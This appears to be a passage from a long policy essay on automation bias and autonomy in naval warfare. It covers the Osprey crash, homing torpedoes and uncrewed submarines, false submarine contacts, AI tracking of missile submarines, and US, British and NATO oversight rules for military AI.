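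At Yakushima, the crew waited for another aircraft to take off. When a message about a failed chip detector appeared, the pilot said he was no longer worried, because he assumed that the earlier warnings had been errors. The flight engineer reminded the crew that the chips caution was still on the screen. The pilot acknowledged this, and the aircraft continued its circuit towards the runway. The gearbox failed about three minutes later.

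Later tests showed that the detection system had worked as designed. The aircraft's vibration sensors had also recorded a sign of trouble in one of the gearbox's bearings after the first chip burn. The crew could not see these data, because ground staff normally downloaded them after a flight. Investigators concluded that the failure had most likely begun with a crack in a small gear beside that bearing.

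The board named the gearbox failure and the pilot's decisions as causes. It also blamed poor risk management and poor crew coordination, which together left the crew with too little sense of urgency. The office that manages the Osprey bore some of the responsibility. Its earlier assessments had found that a failure inside the gearbox was unlikely but could destroy an aircraft and kill its crew. The office did not always pass these findings to the services or change how crews trained to respond. Defense One (2024) reported that this type of gear had never failed before, so the crew had no earlier accident to learn from.

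The crew gave too little weight to six correct warnings, although their procedures allowed most of the delay. The pilot then relied too heavily on a seventh message, perhaps because it was a reassuring explanation for the others. The flight engineer's reminder, the kind of human check that armed forces rely on, didn't change the plan.

Michigan Public (2024) reported that Osprey crews must now land as soon as practical after the first chip burn and as soon as possible after the second. Under these rules, the crew that crashed would have had to look for the nearest safe landing place about 48 minutes earlier, near Miyazaki airport. The stricter rules don't require a better sensor and leave less to a busy pilot's judgement, but they will also cause more diversions for harmless bits of metal. In August 2023, a Japanese Osprey made a precautionary landing after its first chip burn, but the safe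 landing doesn't show whether the gearbox would have failed.

### Comparing the remedies

Showing crews the underlying data would have addressed part of the problem on the Osprey. According to ABC News' *Japan Osprey crash caused by cracks in a gear*, the office that manages the aircraft is working on a system to give pilots vibration data during flight. The pilot could have used that data to check his theory that the chip detector was faulty. But a pilot may struggle to interpret a full vibration chart while preparing to land. The research that Kahn and colleagues cite supports designs that prompt people to verify advice themselves, and indicates that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A single line showing the gearbox's vibration against its normal range might work better than a full chart.

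There is more direct experimental evidence on showing users how confident the software is, and the results are mixed. In a simulation of controlling uncrewed vehicles, volunteers relied less on advice marked as low confidence. They rejected more bad advice but accepted less good advice, took longer and did no better overall. In another experiment, West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets gained nothing by trusting it. Confidence scores can help only if they are well calibrated, and even then people may not use them well.

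A false alarm rate describes the software's past record rather than a single alert. Volunteers who searched for underwater mines trusted the software more when they knew this rate, and their own judgements became more consistent. Consistency would help a sonar crew, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the crew would find more mines.

Asking people for their own judgement first should stop the machine's answer from shaping how they first read the evidence. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment cannot show whether this works, because every participant answered before seeing any advice. Young members of the public still switched to wrong answers at a rate of about 18%, so the method does not remove automation bias. A fair test would show half the participants the advice first. Because the method takes time, it would suit a mechanic with a part on the bench or a crew deciding whether one contact justifies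 an attack, but operators cannot listen to every sound from 32 sonobuoys before the software screens it.

Inserting known test cases would measure errors that the aircraft experiment left out. Suppose an instructor plays 20 recordings of a submarine into a crew's sonar feeds during training and prevents the software from raising an alert. If the crew finds 12 of them, but finds 18 in a similar set when working without the software, the software has probably made the crew less watchful. The instructor would have to tell the crew quickly which recordings were tests, so that nobody reported a false submarine or dismissed a real one as a test. Neither Horowitz and Kahn nor Kahn and colleagues tried this method, so the argument for it rests on what it could measure.

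Regular practice without the system is meant to preserve the skills people need when the software fails. Babick, in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, compares the risk of losing these skills to the effect of GPS, which he says weakened the US Navy's ability to navigate by the stars within a generation. The comparison is plausible, but it doesn't show how much practice a sonar operator or mechanic would need. Recording the results of each practice session would show whether a crew's unaided performance was falling.

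### Proposals for AI aboard destroyers

Babick, a retired naval officer who works for EdgeRunner and has worked on putting AI on ships, writes for a destroyer's executive officer (XO), the second in command. He expects AI to help crews prioritise repairs, summarise logs, find emergency procedures and train. He wants it to run on the ship without a network connection, show the data behind its recommendations and state its uncertainty. If it fails, he wants it to fail "loudly enough that watch standers notice".

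The Osprey crash supports the demand for noticeable warnings, because the first five were silent and disappeared when a crew member acknowledged them. But a message about a failure can also mislead, as when the pilot took the detector's failure as a reason to dismiss earlier warnings. A better message would have added that the chips caution still applied and that the crew should land as soon as possible. Louder alerts can also distract people from their work, as voices did to the 95 people classifying images in the underwater-vehicle study.

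Babick calls the human in the loop the real safeguard against confident but wrong outputs, and wants sailors to ask what data led to a recommendation and what the software left out. The experiments only partly support this, because people who had formed their own view first still accepted some bad advice. Asking these questions also takes time that a destroyer's crew may not have. Babick describes sailors who work six hours on and six hours off for weeks. If an engineer received 40 recommendations during a six-hour watch and spent five minutes on each, the checks would take more than half the watch. The engineer would have to save the full set of questions for recommendations that could cause serious harm.

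Babick also warns that a maintenance model trained on peacetime sailing may give dangerously inaccurate advice in combat, when the crew pushes equipment beyond its normal limits and has the least time to check the advice. He therefore wants an XO to ask, before accepting any AI tool, whether a manual process exists, whether sailors can work without the tool and whether the crew still has the knowledge it needs.

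An XO could test the second of these questions every month. Engineers would rank the ship's open repairs without the software, then compare their rankings with what later failed. If their rankings got worse over a year while the software's stayed accurate, the crew would be losing the ability to notice when the software was wrong.

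## The record of homing weapons, armed uncrewed craft and mistaken attacks

Navies delegated part of the decision to attack long before machine learning. Since 1943, crews have fired torpedoes that steer themselves towards sound, and each launch leaves some of the choice of target to the weapon. Navies could delegate much more of that choice by using uncrewed craft that carry torpedoes.

### Torpedoes that steer towards sound

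Germany and the United States both began using acoustic homing torpedoes in 1943. The American one was the Mark 24, which the US Navy called a mine to hide what it was. It had four hydrophones spaced around its body and turned toward the side where the sound was louder. Its speed of about 12 knots was enough to catch a submerged U-boat but not one racing away on the surface, so aircrews dropped it where a U-boat had just dived. The figures usually cited for the war are 204 torpedoes dropped at submarines, 37 submarines sunk and 18 damaged, or about one sinking for every five or six torpedoes.

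The aircrew had usually seen the U-boat before it dived, so a person had already classified the target by eye. The torpedo only had to find the loudest thing nearby during a run of about ten minutes.

Germany's T5 torpedo homed on the propellers of the escort ships that hunted U-boats. The Allies soon towed noisemakers behind their ships to draw it away. The torpedo could also circle back towards the submarine that had fired it, so U-boat crews dived deep and kept quiet after a launch. They could then judge the result only by listening for explosions. In the T5's first big convoy battle, in September 1943, they claimed about a dozen escorts. The Allies had lost three, and a fourth never returned to service, so the crews' claims were a poor guide to how well the torpedo worked.

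A modern crew still decides that a contact is a hostile submarine and that no friendly vessel is in the way. The crew then sets limits on the torpedo, such as how far it runs before its homing sensor switches on, or a minimum depth that keeps it below passing ships. After launch, the torpedo searches, selects an echo or a noise, follows it, and may turn back and try again if it misses. A heavyweight torpedo fired from a submarine often trails a wire that the crew can use to redirect it until the wire breaks. A torpedo dropped from a helicopter has no wire, so the crew cannot recall it.

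The limits can be reliable because they are fixed rules that people can check before launch. The Royal Navy (2021) reported that the submarine HMS Talent fired the Spearfish, a British heavyweight torpedo, at itself three times in a three-day trial, after the crew had programmed it to pass at a safe distance. But a depth limit protects only vessels outside the depths the torpedo is allowed to enter. A torpedo travelling at 40 knots takes 15 minutes to reach a submarine 10 nautical miles away. In that time, a second submarine moving at eight knots could travel two nautical miles and end up closer to the torpedo than the target is. A minimum depth would not protect the second submarine, though it would protect a fishing boat in the same place.

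Combat provides little evidence of how often torpedoes attack the wrong target. Spearfish entered service in the early 1990s, and no crew had fired it in combat by September 2020, according to the Royal Navy (2020). UNIAN's *Британський підводний дрон запустив смертоносну торпеду Mark 48*, a Ukrainian news report that draws on Forbes, says that a US submarine sank the Iranian warship IRIS Dena in March 2026 with a Mk 48, the US Navy's equivalent of Spearfish. A single hit on a surface ship is almost no evidence of the torpedo's error rate against submarines. UNIAN also reports that the US Navy is working on a torpedo that aircraft could release from much higher than most current ones. The longer fall would give the submarine more time to move, so the torpedo would have to do more of the searching.

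### CAPTOR and the waiting torpedo

The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, short for "encapsulated torpedo", could wait months for a target, while a homing torpedo searches for minutes. The Navy brought it into service in 1979 and has since retired it. The mine consisted of a Mk 46 torpedo in a capsule anchored in deep water, with acoustic sensors that detected passing vessels. Its electronics screened out surface ships. When they classified a sound as a submarine within range, the capsule opened and the torpedo swam out to attack, without anyone approving the launch or knowing that it was about to happen.

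By the definition used here, CAPTOR was an autonomous weapon system, and it classified targets without machine learning. The people who laid it decided where to place it and when it would be active. Public descriptions differ on how well it could tell a friendly submarine from a hostile one, so the safest way to protect friendly crews was to keep them out of the area.

The long wait matters because each passing vessel is another chance of an error. Suppose 20 harmless vessels a day come within range of such a mine, and it mistakes one in 1,000 for a hostile submarine. A torpedo that searches for ten minutes will probably meet none of them. Over 90 days the mine will meet 1,800, and would be expected to attack one or two if it had more than one torpedo. A real CAPTOR had only one, so each mine could attack at most one vessel, but a field of them could attack several.

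### The launch from Excalibur

An uncrewed submarine can carry a torpedo to its target instead of waiting on the seabed. On 13 September 2026, the Royal Navy's XV Excalibur, an experimental craft 12 metres long and displacing 19 tonnes, launched a Mk 48 torpedo at a test range on the north-west coast of Scotland. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) describes this as the first torpedo launch by either Britain or the United States from an uncrewed underwater vessel.

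Allison (2026) reports in *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* that the US Navy called the weapon an exercise torpedo, while the British government called the event a live firing. An exercise torpedo normally carries recording equipment in place of a warhead. The torpedo almost certainly could not explode, but the two descriptions are compatible if "live" meant that a real torpedo left the craft and ran.

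Military Times' *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (2026) quotes the US Navy's statement that the test "validated the mechanical, electrical, and software integration" of the torpedo and the craft, Excalibur. At about 19 feet, the Mk 48 is too long for Excalibur's payload bay, and video appears to show it dropping from a cradle under the hull. The navies did not say that Excalibur had found, classified or chosen a target.

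None of these reports names the person who authorised the launch. TechRadar's *US, UK Navy launch heavyweight torpedo from unmanned vessel* says the project was approved in February 2026 and lists the organisations involved, including the Royal Navy and the US Navy's Rapid Capabilities Office, but approving a project is different from giving the order to fire. The Maritime Executive's *AUKUS Partners Test-Fire Torpedo From Drone Submarine off Scotland* says the torpedo was "fired remotely", which suggests that a person sent the command. Shephard Media's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* mentions a management system fitted to "fire and control" the torpedo. Neither article says whether the operator could have stopped the torpedo after launch.

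The reports disagree even about the torpedo's version, which The Maritime Executive gives as Mod 7 and Shephard Media as Mod 4. An official account of who gave the order, over what link and with what power to cancel it would settle the most important question about the trial while revealing little about the torpedo's performance.

That question may become explicit in the next phase. Project CUTLASS will use the Dive-XL, a longer-range uncrewed submarine from Anduril, and Naval Today lists command and control and "tactical employment scenarios" among the project's subjects. SlashGear's *The US Navy Wants This Autonomous Sub For Deploying Heavy Payloads* gives the Dive-XL a range of about 2,000 nautical miles and says it can deploy the Copperhead, a smaller autonomous vehicle that can carry explosives.

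### An operator who cannot answer

In August 2025, the Royal Navy communicated with the submerged Excalibur from the other side of the world (Royal Navy, 2025). TechRadar reports that a command centre in Australia controlled the craft in British waters, about 10,000 miles away. The Maritime Executive notes that it is unclear what technology the navies used or how the craft and the centre shared information about the craft's surroundings. The exercise took place in friendly waters, so it gives little idea of how well the link would hold if an enemy tried to disrupt it.

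Physical limits severely restrict communication with submerged craft. Sound takes about 33 seconds to travel 50 kilometres underwater and carries little data over that distance. Very low-frequency radio reaches a short way below the surface, so navies use it to send orders to submarines, but a submerged craft cannot reply that way. An operator might be able to broadcast an order to stop attacking to an uncrewed submarine, but could not use the same link to look at a contact before approving an attack.

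An uncrewed craft might raise an antenna to send its evidence and wait for an answer, but this could reveal its position, and the target would move in the meantime. Excalibur carries an atomic clock that helps it navigate for long periods without surfacing for a satellite fix, which removes one occasion for contact. Breaking Defense quotes Bryan Clark's estimate that some underwater drones could work without outside help for weeks or months, depending on the task.

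When a crewed submarine loses contact with headquarters, its captain has to decide whether to fire without consulting them. The captain can still listen to the sound again, ask the sonar operator what else it could be, and consider whether an attack still makes sense. An uncrewed submarine that is out of contact has nobody aboard to do this. If it has permission to attack, it is closer to a CAPTOR mine that can move than to a crewed submarine.

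The table compares the last decision that a person makes for each weapon.

| Weapon | Last human decision | Time from that decision to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mark 24 or other air-dropped torpedo | Dropping it near a contact | Minutes |
| Wire-guided torpedo | Steering it, until the wire breaks | Seconds or minutes |
| CAPTOR mine | Laying it in an area | Up to months |
| Uncrewed craft that must ask first | Approving an attack on one contact | Minutes |
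| Uncrewed craft with permission in advance | Sending it out with an area and a type of target | Days to months |

### Approval for every attack

The best argument for requiring a person to approve every attack is that software may be unable to determine whether an attack is still permitted. Even a perfect classifier could only identify a contact's class of submarine. Suppose a craft leaves port with permission to attack a certain class, loses communication for 72 hours, and a ceasefire begins after 48. For the last 24 hours, every correct classification could lead to an unlawful and disastrous attack. Classifiers are also far from perfect. On public recordings of merchant ships, they did much worse with vessels missing from their training data, and a navy's training data may well not include an enemy's newest submarine.

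Supporters of delegation can reply that if uncrewed craft may attack only while in contact with an operator, an enemy could disarm every craft that depends on a link or cable by jamming or cutting it. They can add that human approval may be a weak safeguard if the operator receives only the word "submarine" and a bearing. West Point cadets accepted some wrong advice even when they could see the evidence, and an operator who cannot see it would have even less reason to object. Navies also already accept torpedoes that choose a target after launch.

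These points are serious, but they support delegation in some situations more than others, and most clearly in self-defence. If a ship detects a torpedo two nautical miles away approaching at 40 knots, the crew has three minutes to respond. An uncrewed craft could launch an interceptor in that time without asking anyone, and a false alarm would usually waste only the interceptor. The case for delegation is weaker for firing back at the submarine that launched the torpedo, because there are people aboard and the bearing may point to another vessel.

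The case for letting an uncrewed craft fire without waiting is weaker when it is defending only itself. Nobody aboard will die if it waits, so the navy would be risking other people's lives to save equipment. The case is stronger if the craft is escorting a crewed ship.

Lost communications alone seem a poor reason to let an uncrewed craft attack vessels. By default, it could keep tracking or withdraw, though some submarines would then escape. A navy at war might find that unacceptable in an area from which it had excluded its own submarines and where neutral ones had no reason to be. Advance permission to attack would then need at least a boundary, an expiry time short enough that the political situation was unlikely to change, and a broadcast order that could cancel it. Even with these limits, the person who drew the boundary would be approving attacks on contacts that nobody had yet heard.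 The record of contacts that people mistook for submarines suggests how often such attacks could hit the wrong target.

### British attacks in the Falklands War

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, in April 1982. Two of its submarines took part in the war. On 25 April, British helicopters caught one of them, the Santa Fe, on the surface off South Georgia and damaged it so badly that its crew abandoned it. After that, only the San Luis remained at sea. It attacked British ships without success, survived a long hunt on 1 May, and returned to port on about 19 May, before the war ended on 14 June.

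During those weeks, British ships and helicopters attacked many suspected submarines. Published totals range from about 150 to more than 200 weapons and often do not separate torpedoes from depth charges and mortar bombs. The number of mistaken contacts must be smaller, because a crew might drop several weapons on one contact. No attack hit the San Luis, but a few may have been aimed at it, since it was close to British ships on some days and its crew reported hearing explosions.

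The dates are firmer evidence than the totals, because any attack on a suspected submarine after the San Luis reached port was an attack on something else. In an account that became widely known in 2013, a crew member of the frigate HMS Brilliant described torpedoes hitting whales after the ship detected small sonar contacts. Wrecks, schools of fish and layers in the water can also return echoes.

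The crews may have been careful despite the low success rate. The British had two aircraft carriers, and losing one could have lost them the war. If losing a carrier were as bad as wasting 1,000 torpedoes, and an attack would certainly stop the submarine, firing would be worthwhile whenever the chance that a contact was a submarine exceeded 0.1%. At that threshold, the policy may be right even though nearly every attack is a mistake. Its use is limited in practice because a ship carries only a few torpedoes and may need them when a real submarine arrives.

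Attacking on such weak evidence was tolerable mainly because an error would have endangered few people. The British kept their own submarines in separate patrol areas, and neutral submarines were unlikely to be nearby. A navy that gave an uncrewed craft the same threshold for attack in the Baltic or the South China Sea, where several countries' submarines operate, could sink a neutral submarine. The right threshold therefore depends on which other submarines may be nearby, which cannot be determined from the acoustic evidence.

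Better classification would have helped the British, and this is the strongest humanitarian argument for AI in submarine hunting. Whales, unlike foreign submarines, are easy to record, so the training data could include thousands of their calls and echoes. If software had correctly dismissed half of the false contacts, British crews would have saved many weapons and killed fewer whales. But they would also have needed to know how often the software mistook a submarine for a false contact.

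### Sounds in Swedish waters

In October 1981, a Soviet submarine ran aground near the Swedish naval base at Karlskrona, which gave Sweden good reason to believe that foreign submarines were entering its waters. A year later, the Swedish Navy used depth charges and mines against suspected intruders at Hårsfjärden, south of Stockholm. It found no submarine, but Sweden formally protested to the Soviet Union in 1983. A government inquiry concluded only in 2001 that the evidence did not identify the country responsible.

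Over the following years, naval hydrophones repeatedly picked up a crackling noise, like frying bacon, that analysts called the "typical sound" and took as evidence of a submarine. In 1996 the navy let two civilian scientists, Magnus Wahlberg and Håkan Westerberg, hear the recordings. They worked out that the noise probably came from bubbles, and traced it to herring, which release gas from an opening near the anus. A large school could produce enough bubbles to sound like a single big object. The Swedish military had separately concluded in 1995 that some other sounds came from swimming mink.

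Herring do not explain all the reported intrusions. A submarine did run aground in 1981, and fish cannot account for visual sightings or marks on the seabed. The typical sound did not lead to the hunt at Hårsfjärden either. No one knows how many reported intrusions were really fish, because a report might be based on a sound, a sighting or both.

This case is more troubling for machine learning than that of the whales in the South Atlantic. Suppose the navy had trained a classifier in 1990 with the typical sound labelled "submarine". The software would have classified new recordings of herring as submarines with high confidence, and a test against the navy's own labels would have shown excellent accuracy. More recordings from more stations would have made the wrong classification look more certain. A confidence score can help identify unfamiliar sounds, but it would not have revealed this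 error because the classifier had learned the sound under the wrong label.

Scientists who knew about fish checked the sounds and corrected the mistake made by the analysts, who were experts on ships. Secrecy had probably delayed that check, since outsiders could not suggest herring for a sound they had never heard. Navies that train classifiers today could reduce the risk of similar mistakes by requiring independent evidence, such as a visual sighting or the vessel's own record of its track, before anyone labels a sound as a submarine.

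### When accurate tracking is dangerous

Correctly classifying a submarine that carries nuclear ballistic missiles can be as dangerous as misclassifying one. These submarines hide for weeks at a time so that they can survive a surprise attack on their country. An enemy that expects them to retaliate is meant to be deterred from attacking. Britain and France each aim to keep at least one at sea at all times.

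Suppose one country can follow the only missile submarine that another country has at sea. It may only want to know where the submarine is, but the government that owns the submarine can't be sure of this. In a crisis, that government has to consider that it might lose its ability to retaliate within minutes, and better tracking gives it more reason for alarm. It could send more submarines to sea, attack the vessels that are following, or prepare to launch its missiles on the first warning of an attack instead of waiting for proof. The last response would make a false warning much more dangerous.

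The submarine's captain could also react. Missile submarines carry torpedoes for self-defence. Tringham reports in *Spearfish Mod 1 heavyweight torpedo completes SATs onboard Vanguard-class SSBN* that the upgraded Spearfish has completed its acceptance tests on Britain's missile submarines. A captain who detects an armed uncrewed craft close behind may be unable to tell whether anyone controls it.

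A country might threaten missile submarines without meaning to. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen warned that a conventional campaign against Soviet submarines in northern waters could destroy missile submarines too, and that Soviet leaders might see this as the start of a nuclear attack. A classifier that labels contacts "hostile submarine" without distinguishing missile submarines from others would add to this danger.

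During the Cold War, American submarines followed Soviet missile submarines, sometimes for long periods, and neither side started a war over it, which is somewhat reassuring. The Soviet Navy adapted by keeping its newer missile submarines close to home, where it could defend them. But this is only one case, and a crewed submarine can follow only one target at a time. Cheap uncrewed craft might one day follow every missile submarine a country has.

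### Could AI expose missile submarines?

The case that it could rests on combining many weak signals. According to Breaking Defense, Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told a media roundtable that sensitive sensors have long existed and that the difficulty is separating signal from noise. Machine learning addresses that difficulty. It could also use sensors that navies once rejected because they picked up too much, and new quantum sensors that respond to tiny changes in magnetism or gravity.

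Small gains in processing can greatly reduce the number of sensors needed. Suppose a missile submarine may be anywhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, an area the size of Canada, and each sensor can detect it within 10 kilometres. Covering the whole area would take about 32,000 sensors. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance, so software that could detect a sound a quarter as strong would double the range to 20 kilometres and cut the number of sensors to about 8,000. In deep water, layers can trap sound so that it weakens more slowly, roughly in proportion to distance. The same software would then quadruple the range and cut the number to about 2,000.

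Supporters of this view can also argue that a network does not need a certain detection from any one sensor. Averaging 100 independent readings of the same faint source, taken by different sensors or at successive moments, reduces random noise to a tenth of its level in a single reading. Submarine designers have to keep every machine aboard quiet for decades, while the forces hunting them can update their software every month and apply it to old recordings.

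By the same arithmetic, designers can cancel the whole gain from the better software by reducing a submarine's noise to a quarter. The ocean layers that carry some sounds a long way also create shadow zones that a submarine can use, and no program can recover a sound that never reached the sensor. Averaging removes random noise, but not the noise from a storm or shipping lane that many sensors pick up at once.

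Larger networks also raise more false alarms. At the false alarm rate in the earlier sonobuoy example, 8,000 sensors would raise about 69,000 false alerts a day. Even at a thousandth of that rate, there would be 69 a day, compared with perhaps a handful of real submarines. Comparing data from neighbouring sensors would remove many of these, but the opposing navy could create more with decoys that imitate the sound of its submarines. It could also cut cables, destroy sensors, send false data, or move its submarines under the Arctic ice. A navy with only a few recordings of a foreign missile submarine would also struggle to train or test the classifier.

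A brief detection is also much less useful than continuous tracking, because the area that could hold the submarine grows quickly once the sensor loses contact. An attacker who wanted to prevent retaliation would have to locate every missile submarine at the same time. If the attacker had a 90% chance of locating each of five submarines, and the errors were independent, the chance of locating all five would be about 59%. That leaves about a 41% chance that at least one submarine would survive with its missiles.

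The two sides therefore disagree partly about quantities that outsiders can't measure, such as how far away today's sensors can detect today's quietest submarines, and about whether software will improve faster than submarines get quieter. They also assume different fleet sizes and sea areas. The reply is convincing for a country with several submarines spread across an ocean. It is weaker for a country that keeps only one submarine at sea, because a 90% chance of locating that submarine is a 90% chance of locating every submarine it has at sea. It is also weaker for a country whose submarines must pass through a narrow strait that a few dozen sensors could cover.

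The larger disagreement is about what counts as a threat. The physical arguments concern whether a navy could destroy every missile submarine, but a government in a crisis responds to what it fears. It may have seen only announcements that AI is finding submarines faster than people can, without detection rates, and might put its missiles on higher alert against a tracking network that doesn't work.

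## Oversight rules and responsibility for errors

A named person has to sign that a US military aircraft is fit before it flies, and three senior officials normally have to approve a weapon that chooses its own targets before the United States develops it. Software that identifies which contact is a submarine may need neither approval, even though a crew may fire based on that identification.

### Who signs for an aircraft

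The US Air Force calls the maintainer's sign-off an "exceptional release", and the Navy calls its equivalent "safe for flight". Army and Air Force maintainers use a red X to mark a fault that grounds an aircraft, and only an authorised person can clear the mark.

The maintainer certifies that the records show no fault of this kind and that the required inspections are complete, but has no practical way to check whether the monitoring software would have detected a crack. Responsibility for that has to lie with whoever allowed the unit to rely on the software.

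Instruction 4151.22, the Pentagon's 2020 policy on condition-based maintenance plus, does not change who signs off on maintenance. It sets no minimum detection rate, so a programme with poor forecasts could still comply. GAO's eight recommendations on measuring results address part of this weakness, but six are still open.

### When monitoring may replace an inspection

*Cost-Wise Readiness Enabled Through Condition Based Maintenance Plus (CBM+)* (2015) explains that engineers set many inspection and overhaul intervals, with wide safety margins, long before aircraft had monitoring systems. Under ADS-79, the US Army's handbook on condition-based maintenance, engineers can relax these intervals by granting a "CBM credit", which changes the inspection or removal criteria for a component. The change must not increase the aircraft's baseline risk, according to the summary on EverySpec, an online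 library of engineering standards.

Baseline risk is roughly the risk that the Army accepts under its existing manuals. Suppose a manual requires an inspection that finds 80% of gearbox cracks, and a vibration monitor finds 90%. Replacing the inspection with the monitor would halve the share of missed cracks, from 20% to 10%. But if the manual required both and their errors were independent, the two together would miss only 2%. Dropping the inspection would then multiply the missed cracks by five, so the monitor could be denied a credit that it could earn in the first case.

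To show with 90% confidence that the monitor finds more than 80% of cracks, engineers would need 11 cracked gearboxes and an alert on every one. To show that it finds more than 90%, they would need 22, again with an alert on every one. Few fleets produce that many cracked gearboxes, so engineers also damage parts deliberately and run them on test stands, though a notch cut in a workshop may not behave like a crack that grew in service. Taking apart gearboxes that triggered no alert is expensive, but it's the best way to find out which cracks the monitor misses.

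The U.S. Army's *ADS-79A-HDBK, Aeronautical Design Standard* (2009), an early edition of the handbook, covers sensors, data-recording hardware, signal-processing software, data management and methods of analysis. This breadth is sensible, because even a good model cannot analyze flight data lost by an obsolete memory card.

The handbook is guidance and applies only to Army aircraft. Its strength is that an engineering office outside the flying unit judges the evidence. *New standard aviation handbook up for review* (Maneice, 2015) identifies that office as the Aviation Engineering Directorate, the Army's lead body for airworthiness, which was then revising the handbook. According to the magazine *Army Aviation*, the directorate also independently validated depot repair instructions that the Army bought from an outside company.

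### The US directive on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage its own targets after activation, even if an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each attack. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* went further than this, saying that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop. The official may have been counting the person who activates the weapon.

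Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces put it into use. They check the test plans, the legal review and the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it cannot. An uncrewed submarine with permission to attack would therefore need limits much like the boundary and expiry time that make advance permission less dangerous.

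The directive has large exceptions. The table applies it to the weapons and software from the earlier examples. The Pentagon has not published rulings on these systems, so the table's categories are based on the most likely reading of the directive.

| Item | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo dropped on a submarine that the crew has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
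| Torpedo that a crew steers by wire | Outside the directive | No |
| CAPTOR or another mine | Outside the directive | No |
| Interceptor that protects an uncrewed craft from torpedoes, with an operator able to stop it | Autonomous, with a supervising operator | No |
| Uncrewed craft sent to attack any submarine of one class | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Maintenance software | Outside the directive | No |

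A homing torpedo counts as semi-autonomous only if the crew's procedures make it likely that the chosen submarine is the only target within reach when the torpedo's sensor switches on. That is easier to achieve in an empty ocean than in crowded waters such as the Baltic. More oddly, the directive exempts mines, so a new weapon like the CAPTOR mine, which chose its own target months after anyone had touched it, would be exempt. An armed craft that waits on the seabed could be classed as a mine or a vessel, and a navy would avoid the senior review by calling it a mine.

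The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which AGORA lists as enacted. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so the public doesn't know how many weapons have passed or failed.

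### The revision that was due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. The Pentagon's website still has the January 2023 version. The Pentagon may have a revised text that it has not released, but outsiders can judge its conduct only against the 2023 version.

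A new four-star command for uncrewed forces may soon strongly influence how the rules work. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants the command in initial operation by 1 October 2027. The milestones she lists concern staff, legal powers and the choice of a commander, and do not mention the directive.

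The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 kept the directive's wording but changed what the department expects from vendors. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that vendors must now accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took action against it. Such a term would stop a sonar vendor from forbidding the use of its classifier in waters where nobody had tested it. That use might be lawful but unwise, so the navy would have to set the limit itself.

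GAO surveyed officials from 10 of more than 300 AI projects to see how closely they follow the Pentagon's looser guidelines on responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps staff apply the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts by February, so the other projects are unlikely to get much closer attention.

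### British and NATO rules

Britain's main rulebook for military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, including systems that are not weapons. Teams must assess the ethical risks of a system throughout its life, and senior officers are responsible for making sure they do. Riskier systems need approval at a more senior level.

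JSP 936 would therefore cover both a British maintenance model and a British sonar classifier, while the US directive excludes maintenance models and may exclude sonar classifiers. The British approach gives more discretion to the people who rate the risk. If a project team rates a classifier as low-risk because it "only advises", the broad scope of JSP 936 makes little difference.

NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles give allies a common vocabulary, but they do not set acceptable error rates or require a NATO body to approve national systems. Shared software needs more exact rules. For example, if Australia retrains an AUKUS algorithm and Britain later uses it on its aircraft, the reliability principle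 does not specify which country must retest it.

### Weapons reviews and the Hague rules of 1907

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires countries that are party to the protocol to determine whether the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. Britain and Australia are parties. The United States is not, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

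"Means or method of warfare" could cover more than weapons. If a navy starts attacking contacts because a classifier has labelled them, the classifier is arguably part of its method. Lawyers reviewing that method could then ask for the classifier's error rate on fishing boats, since without it they can't judge whether a crew will be able to distinguish civilian vessels. States disagree about what the phrase covers, and few publish their legal reviews.

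The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 deals directly with weapons that nobody controls after launch. It forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target, anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose, and unanchored contact mines that do not become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Its drafters worried that drifting weapons would hit merchant ships.

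These rules do not fit modern weapons well. CAPTOR did not explode on contact, so the wording on contact mines does not cover it. A torpedo of 1907 ran straight, but a homing torpedo that misses may turn round and attack again. The natural reading is that it counts as a miss only when its run ends, which could allow it several attempts and perhaps several targets. Still, the convention regulated weapons by how long they stay dangerous, and the same approach would suit an uncrewed submarine.

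### Two more years of treaty talks

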